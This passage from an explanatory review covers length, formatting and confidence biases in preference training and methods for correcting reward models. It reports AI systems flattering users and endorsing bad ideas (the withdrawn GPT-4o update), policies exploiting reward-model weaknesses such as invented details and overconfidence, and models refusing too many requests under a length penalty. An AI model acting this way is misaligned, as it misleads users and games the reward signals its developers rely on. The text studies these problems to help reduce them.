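Feuer and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on different SFT data, before and after DPO. They measured knowledge, instruction following and safety using tests with known answers, and compared the results with each model's win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto.

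| SFT data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | LLM judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 | 4.3% to 12.4% |
| Magpie | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 | 18.0% to 40.8% |
| UltraChat | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 | 9.2% to 13.8% |

After DPO, the win rate rose by half in one case and nearly tripled in another, while the knowledge score fell slightly each time. Safety improved, clearly so for Magpie. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error. Most of what the tests measured barely changed, although the win rates alone would suggest that DPO had made the models far better. Some of the rise in win rates may reflect real improvements that the tests don't cover, such as clearer explanations.

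These are small models trained on one preference dataset. DPO doesn't always lower accuracy, and three rounds of it raised the mathematics score in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on formatting. Rankings of leading models also suggest that preference and accuracy are loosely related. Among eight models that Feuer and colleagues compared, Chatbot Arena scores correlated at 0.65 and 0.68 with results on two collections of tests with known answers. Scores from Arena-Hard-Auto's LLM judge correlated less strongly with the same collections, at 0.51 and 0.40.

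### Confident wording

Readers often judge how likely an answer is to be right by its length or tone. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's explanations and asked how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

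Assertive wording has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive models' answers sounded and found that this changed how many factual errors raters perceived. They also gave preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

A model's tone helps readers if it sounds sure when it is right and doubtful when it may be wrong. But a rater who can't check an answer can judge only its tone, and so rates a confident error as highly as a confident correct answer. Instructions to raters can also make a model sound less confident, as OpenAI's request for epistemic humility may have done with InstructGPT.

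### Agreement with the user

People are also more likely to prefer an answer that agrees with them, as Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistaken view over one that corrected it.

This bias should be stronger in users than in paid raters, who have less reason to enjoy flattery of somebody else's view. That may be why the human raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, unlike the LLM judges, showed no clear preference for sycophantic answers.

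In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

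Results from OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Perceived quality had risen on the measures OpenAI was watching, and the problem became obvious only when many more people used the model. This account comes from OpenAI, which did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

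GPT-4o is no longer a current model, but the case is still useful because it involved a real product. Chandna and colleagues doubt the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but they agree that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on the judgements of paid annotators.

### The same words, delivered differently

The way an answer appears on the screen can change whether people think it is correct. Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied what happened when Compar:IA, the French chatbot comparison site, sometimes did not stream its answers.

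From March 2026, if a model had already answered a user's opening prompt, the site chose at random whether to show a new answer as the model wrote it or a stored answer from the same model all at once. Many stored answers had been shown both gradually and all at once, so the researchers could compare votes on identical wording.

Across 265 such texts, the same answer won 57% of decisive votes when the site streamed it and 29% when the site showed it immediately. Users more often described the immediate version as incomplete, superficial or incorrect, even though the wording was identical. Users' reports that an answer is incorrect therefore partly reflect something other than correctness.

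This is close to the kind of randomised trial that would help settle the effects of formatting. The difference is very large, but it applies to repeated opening prompts on one site, and the researchers can't tell what causes it. People may think an answer took more effort when they see it being written, or they may find text easier to read when it appears gradually.

Chen and colleagues also examined cases where heavy traffic slowed the streaming. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers gained no detectable advantage, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait. This casts doubt on Scale's suggestion that users take a longer wait as a sign of more careful work. However, a slower first exchange made users less likely to ask another question, an effect that a vote between two answers doesn't record.

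### When extra length doesn't help

Some traits that appeal to raters don't make readers more confident or easier to persuade. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people a fictional decision about the budget for a flood barrier. After reading the experts' recommendation, each participant talked to an AI assistant that argued against it. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some versions added praise and emojis, related their explanations to the participant's job or hobbies, or did both.

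The plain version was the most persuasive. More than half of its users lost confidence in the experts, compared with around 44% of those who saw a version that was only friendly or only personal. A version that was both friendly and personal was about as persuasive as the plain one. Explanations related to the participant's background were about 21 words longer, but they were no more persuasive.

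However, the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of the personal references, and the added words were analogies that said nothing new about the budget, so the experiment doesn't contradict Steyvers and colleagues. More worryingly, 54–60% of participants who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Because Yazan and colleagues wrote the scenario so that neither side was right, this result shows how readily people deferred to the assistant, but not whether their decisions got worse.

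Longer answers also aren't always harder to understand. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health. They counted how often users repeated a request or asked for clarification after a misunderstanding, and treated both as signs of difficulty. Length and formatting had no fixed relationship with either sign. Users repeated requests less often when short answers had a more varied vocabulary, but this difference shrank as answers got longer.

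These measures capture only the difficulties that users notice. Someone who fully understands a false answer has no reason to ask again. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on error detection in which Friedman and colleagues varied the length of a model's explanations. When the model's reasoning was wrong, people spotted the mistake most accurately with medium-length explanations. Very short ones may leave out the step that contains the error, and long ones may make it harder to find, but both possibilities would need testing.

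### Which tasks raters can judge

Preference training has also made models more truthful in some respects. InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that supplied the relevant text, and raters scored Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF models higher for accuracy. Raters in both studies could see the source text. The reward model in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment also had access to the source, and that experiment is the clearest evidence that such access matters.

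Raters are also the right judges of some qualities. An answer that nobody can follow is of little use even if it is entirely true, and only readers can say whether they found it clear. Preferences are a sensible way to judge the tone of a condolence letter, choose between two titles, or assess a rewritten email whose facts the sender already knows. For these tasks, there may be no better measure of quality than the reader's opinion.

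Raters can also usually judge short summaries and adherence to explicit instructions correctly, because they can compare a summary with a one-page text or count whether an answer has two paragraphs. Checking a summary gets harder as the source gets longer. Many of Wen and colleagues' participants could not check a claim against a 5,000-token passage in three minutes.

Raters can't check answers to medical, legal and scientific questions unless they are experts or have time to look things up. This is how Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models could impress crowd workers without being more accurate than their base models. Advice is also hard to judge because its quality may depend on what happens after the user follows it. For example, users can enjoy an answer that agrees with them when they vote, even if it harms them later.

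Answers in mathematics and programming vary in how easy they are to check. A final number is easy to compare with a known solution, and a program is easy to test if someone has written good tests. A proof, or a program that has to work in unusual cases, is much harder to judge by reading it or trying two simple examples.

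## How to reduce the bias toward length and formatting

Developers can address the bias by changing the preference data, the reward model, the training objective or the instructions given to the finished model. Most published methods make answers shorter or plainer. But some overcorrect, so that the reward model gives good long answers low scores, and others reduce the bias toward length but make the model worse in another way. Developers can detect these problems only by testing the answers that the newly trained model writes.

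### Changing the preference data

The simplest approach is to remove preference pairs until the chosen answer is shorter as often as it is longer. Singhal and colleagues found that this left their WebGPT reward model barely better than chance. Lamparth and colleagues later reported that a policy trained this way won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning, so the correction had probably gone too far.

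Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, added pairs instead of removing them. Suppose a reward model prefers the eight-bullet answer about the wine stain (A) to the short one (B). Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at the length of B without changing its meaning, for example by cutting filler and repetition. It also rewrites B at the length of A.
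2. The reward model compares the answers again. If it now prefers B to the shortened A, length alone has reversed its choice.
3. If more than half of the rewrites reverse the choice, the researchers conclude that the original preference came from length.
4. They add B and the shortened A to the training data as a pair, with B labelled as better.
5. GPT-4o-mini also writes a version of A with the same length but less or worse information. The researchers add this as another pair, with the original A labelled as better.

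The pairs from step 4 train the reward model not to favour an answer for its length, and those from step 5 train it to distinguish answers by content. Kim and colleagues applied the method to about 50,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was the longer one. They classified 47% as length-biased and built about 412,000 training pairs from them.

They then trained policies with 3 billion parameters using PPO and compared the policies' answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19% with the ordinary reward model to 37% with the corrected one, and the answers were 45% shorter.

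Tests of the reward model are less convincing. Kim and colleagues tested the original and corrected reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The original model matched people's preferences on 25% of these pairs and the corrected one on 49%. On the first version of RewardBench, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing would give about 50% on either test, so the method removed much of the bias but left a reward model that barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. Training with it still nearly doubled the win rate, which is surprising and needs repeating with a stronger reward model.

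The Arena test also can't detect overcorrection, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, because the shorter answer is always the right choice. A model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. Some of the new labels may also be wrong, because they depend on what the reward model chooses after the rewrite, not on a fresh human judgement.

### Adding ties

Another option is to add ties to the training data. These are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a feature such as length or emojis, and each version is labelled as chosen half the time. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why adding more ordinary comparisons doesn't have the same effect. If chosen answers tend to be longer, or if better content tends to come in longer answers, more data from the same source repeats the pattern.

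With DPO, the average loss on a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where m is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers. The loss is 0.69 if m is 0, 0.81 if m is 1 and 1.55 if m is 3. Training therefore pushes the difference towards zero. A tie on which the policy is already indifferent has no effect, so Moya and colleagues recommend using the ties with the largest difference in either direction. A developer can find these by running the model on each candidate pair, without training it.

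Researchers tested training with ties, pairs whose answers are treated as equally good, on a safety dataset in which each pair had one safe and one unsafe answer. They added emojis to the answers, usually more to the safe one, and trained Llama 3.2 1B to choose the safe answer. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer without its emojis. In the test data, the unsafe answer usually had more emojis, so a model that relied on them would tend to choose it. The model was right 68.4% of the time when trained with 500 ties picked for their large difference, compared with 59.3% for 500 ties picked at random.

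Pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style are easiest to make with emojis, because removing them leaves the rest of the answer intact. Removing Markdown is almost as easy. Length is harder, because a longer version that adds even one useful fact is no longer equally good. Formatting poses another problem. If every numbered list in the data is labelled as tied with a plain paragraph, the model learns that layout never matters, even for step-by-step instructions. Developers could avoid this by leaving out prompts for which the layout helps.

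### Changing the reward model

A reward model ends in a head, a final layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN, a method from 2024, uses two heads during training, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their combined score to raters' choices and pushes the part that correlates with length into the length head. The developer then discards the length head and trains the language model with the quality score alone.

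According to Lamparth and colleagues, the quality score in the original ODIN experiments had almost no correlation with length, and policies trained with it did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Later attempts to reproduce ODIN were less successful. One ODIN policy won 28% of its comparisons with an ordinary RLHF policy and lost 31%. Kim and colleagues' version had a length-controlled win rate of 12%, down from 17% before reinforcement learning. That drop means the run may simply have failed, so it is weak evidence against the method.

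A variant called ALBM keeps the length head but varies its weight with the prompt, since a request for a detailed comparison needs a longer answer than a request for a date. In a single training run, ALBM gave somewhat shorter answers than the ordinary policy, winning 37% of comparisons with it and losing 28%.

Other methods correct a finished reward model without retraining it. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a method that estimates the average score of answers at each length and subtracts it from each answer's score. Policies trained with the corrected scores had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained with the original scores.

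But a correction estimated across many prompts can be wrong within each one. Suppose that recipe answers average 400 words and a score of 5, trivia answers average 100 words and a score of 2, and length makes no difference to the score within either group. Across both groups, the score still rises by 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting that trend takes 1 point more from a 450-word recipe than from a 350-word one, so the reward model now wrongly favours the shorter recipe. This error affects training because training compares answers to the same prompt.

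Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead change the reward model's internal representation. They start with correct answers to mathematics questions in a concise and a verbose version. The reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. Averaging these lists for the verbose answers, subtracting the average for the concise ones and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p that roughly stands for verbosity. The method then replaces h with

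h − (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far the answer lies in that direction. In a toy example with two numbers, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new representation is (0, 4). The head then computes the score as before, but the verbosity component can no longer affect it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Lamparth and colleagues compared the two corrections on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correlations below are averages that ignore sign, so a preference for short answers counts as much as one for long answers.

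| | No correction | Average score subtracted | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with length within prompts, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correlation of score with length within prompts, GSM8K | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Across all the AlpacaEval prompts pooled together, subtracting the average score reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, this correction slightly increased the reward models' average reliance on length. In three of the five models, it turned a preference for longer AlpacaEval answers into a preference for shorter ones.

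Removing the direction did better here, but Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent test of their method. Nearly all of its gain on GSM8K came from one older reward model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, the method improved the chosen answers for four reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

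### When newer reward models overcorrect

Fein and colleagues also measured how length affects five reward models' preferences on problems with known answers. For each GSM8K problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B write many solutions, then took one correct and one incorrect solution of ordinary length, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. Llama then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, bringing the average to 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one was the original or the longer version.

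None of the five did. The oldest model, based on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when both solutions had ordinary lengths, but usually chose the correct one when it was verbose. It was evidently responding to length. Several newer models instead picked out the correct solution well when it was concise, but more often chose the wrong one when the correct one was verbose.

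The developers of these newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. A mild penalty on the verbose solutions would be sensible, since they use nearly three times as many words for the same result. But a reward model shouldn't score a wrong answer above a correct one just because the correct one is wordy. A policy trained with a reward model that does this could learn to leave out steps it needs.

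A reward model can also penalise verbosity in one setting and score longer answers higher in another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, still had a correlation of 0.27 between length and score on RewardBench 2, perhaps partly because the longer answers there are better. Removing the verbosity direction raised the correlation slightly, to 0.31, as expected if the method removed a penalty on length. The same procedure lowered the DeBERTa model's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

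The method doesn't work for every bias. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred it 24–63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Fein and colleagues couldn't remove this tendency without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other problems. The reward models seem to represent agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one in much the same way.

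### Changing the training objective

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty for length during training. In reinforcement learning, the penalty usually grows with the number of tokens. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO by subtracting a fixed amount per token from the implicit reward.

Their penalty worked well on HH dialogues but less well on TL;DR summaries. With β at 0.05, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% without a penalty to 45% or 44%, depending on the penalty's strength. Park and colleagues considered the drop not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither analysis accounts for variation between runs.

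A weakness of a fixed length penalty is that it deducts the same amount of reward for every token. If the penalty is 4 points per 100 tokens, a 100-token paragraph has to raise the score by more than 4 points to increase the total reward, whether it repeats the question or warns that two cleaning products are dangerous together.

SimPO, another method from 2024, changes how DPO calculates the implicit reward. It uses no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

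score = (β / number of tokens) × log π(y|x)

DPO's sum over tokens magnifies the effect of length. SimPO avoids this by averaging, but it doesn't remove the preference for long answers from the data. If raters usually choose answers with an extra section of advice, SimPO can still make such sections more probable. SimPO also drops the reference model, so comparing it with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Lamparth and colleagues found no published result that isolates it, and they note that the developers of a later method couldn't reproduce SimPO's reported scores.

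### Giving instructions after training

The easiest option is to tell the trained model how to write. Chat products normally place a system prompt, a set of written instructions, before each conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published general rules for its models, and the system prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps have both included guidance on length and formatting. Users can also ask for plain paragraphs or answers under 100 words, for example through ChatGPT's custom instructions.

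Instructions are a particularly good way to control formatting because the right layout depends on where the answer appears. The same model may need to use headings in a report, plain text in an email and no visual layout in a spoken reply, so a single reward for formatting can't suit all three.

However, an instruction only works as far as the model follows it, and it doesn't change habits it doesn't mention. It can also have side effects, as when a model told to be brief about the wine stain cuts the warning about the tumble dryer and keeps the cheerful opening sentence. Developers should therefore test instructions as carefully as changes to training.

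### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when training penalises length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, which compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. The policy wrote four answers at a time, of up to 256 tokens each, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored them. The total reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

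The experiments used penalty weights λ of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. At a weight of 8, cutting 25 tokens from an answer reduces the penalty on its reward by 2 points.

After training, they tested the models on MMLU and on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which the models answered in free text. The models also gave a probability that each TriviaQA answer was correct. The table includes the calibration error, which measures the gap between these probabilities and the models' actual accuracy.

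| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Answers became shorter, as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But at the highest penalty, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while the model became slightly more confident, and its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. These problems did not appear with λ at 0, so the penalty caused them, not reinforcement learning in general. There was no clear change in how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it.

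When one way to score well is removed, the policy is still trained to raise its reward, so it may exploit another feature that the reward model favours. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Confidence is a likely candidate. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers and found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hedging also makes an answer longer, so a length penalty gives the policy a second reason to avoid it.

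This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, since a model can leave out "I think" and still name the right city. The experiment didn't directly test whether optimising for confidence made the policy less accurate, and the penalty may have damaged its answers in some other way. The size of the loss is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29–52% for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty. The changes at a penalty weight of 4 were too small to be clear. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can do this kind of harm, but not how often.

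The reward model had other exploitable weaknesses. In a separate audit, researchers rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with the judgements of a leading language model. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured 10 that the language model disliked. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

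Excessive refusal is another possible substitute. In another experiment, a team trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using a length penalty, but their win rates still declined late in training. The main remaining problem was that the models refused too many requests, although the team only gave examples of this and didn't compare how often models refused with and without the penalty.

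### Why tests on fixed answers miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench, to see whether its scores still rise with length and whether it still picks the better answer in each pair. But other models wrote those answers before the correction, so a policy trained with the corrected reward model may write kinds of answers that are rare or absent in the test.

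Lamparth and colleagues proved that this limits every test on a fixed set of answers, however many features it measures. Their proof uses a simple model with three features: length, confidence and quality. The original reward adds all three together, the correction removes length, and only quality really matters. All features have a standard deviation of 1 among the starting model's answers, and confidence and quality are unrelated. Under the optimal policy, the correction then has these effects:

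change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

Both correlations are those among the starting model's own answers. If its longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length had been raising quality as a side effect, and the correction takes that benefit away. If its longer answers tend to be less confident, rewarding length had been holding confidence down, and the correction releases it. With β at 1, four different starting models could respond like this:

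| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any test on those answers gives the same result in each case. This is true even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer, because the outcome depends on the starting model, which the test doesn't cover.

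A partial exception is when the starting model itself wrote the test answers. A developer can then estimate the result of training by giving more weight to the answers that training would make more common. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model mostly writes answers that the starting model rarely produced, which is also when the developer needs it most.

### What published remedies have measured

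Lamparth et al. surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference training, including ODIN, SimPO and the methods of Kim et al., Park et al., Huang et al. and Fein et al. None of the papers reported enough to show that its correction had worked without making something else worse.

Five of the methods lowered quality in at least one setting, although for two of them the only evidence comes from tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve improved the answers of newly trained or selected policies, but their developers didn't check a full set of other features. The remaining thirteen papers had no result that isolated the method's effect on the quality of new answers. No paper measured how confident the new answers were.

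The twelve methods with better answers may still be improvements overall, and even a correction that raises confidence slightly could be worth having if it makes the answers much more useful. But a developer choosing between them can't tell from the papers which ones have hidden drawbacks.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) learns separate corrections for features such as length, formatting, confidence, emojis and agreement with the user. For each new dataset, it ranks these features by how strongly they influence the reward model's scores and corrects several at once. It changes only the weights of that model's head.

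The researchers then trained two policies with GRPO and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the new answers. The verbosity and agreement scores measure unnecessary length and excessive agreement, so lower scores are better.

| Policy and reward | Quality, out of 10 | Verbosity | Agreement | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
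| Qwen3-4B, corrected reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the corrected reward, answers were shorter and depended less on the user's opinion, and their quality was as good or slightly better. This suggests that reducing one bias doesn't have to increase another, at least when a developer corrects several biases together. But these measures don't include factual accuracy or confidence, which both got worse under the GRPO length penalty. An LLM judge may also overlook errors in a well-written answer.

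### How to check a correction

The following procedure builds on Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations and works for a change to the data, the reward model or the objective:

1. Before training, list the features to measure and decide how large a loss in accuracy would be unacceptable. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards.
2. Train the same starting model twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, using the same prompts and several random seeds. As a cheaper first test, have the starting model write 64 answers to each prompt and let each reward model pick one.
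3. Measure the length of the new answers and how often they contain lists, headings, bold text and emojis. Compare answers to the same prompt, since an average over all prompts can hide opposite changes.
4. Ask factual questions with known answers and have the model state how confident it is. Include questions that it must answer in its own words, because multiple-choice accuracy held steady in the GRPO experiment while accuracy on TriviaQA fell.
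5. Question the model's correct answers and count how often it gives them up. Also correct its wrong answers, so that a model that never changes its mind doesn't look like a success.
6. Have people who can check the content compare the two models' answers without knowing which is which.
7. Repeat the test with a starting model from a different family, since the same correction can help one model and harm another.

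The accuracy test needs many questions. If two models answer 56% and 52% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points when each model gets its own set of questions, so a real loss of 4 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, but differences between seeds can still be larger than the standard error.

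If accuracy falls, the developer can repeat the test with a half-strength correction. If accuracy then recovers while answers remain shorter, the original correction was too strong. If accuracy falls at every strength, the extra length probably contained useful information, and the developer needs a method that distinguishes that information from padding. Even if the test finds no problems, it covers only the features on the list, so a sample of the new answers is worth reading for changes that nobody thought to measure.
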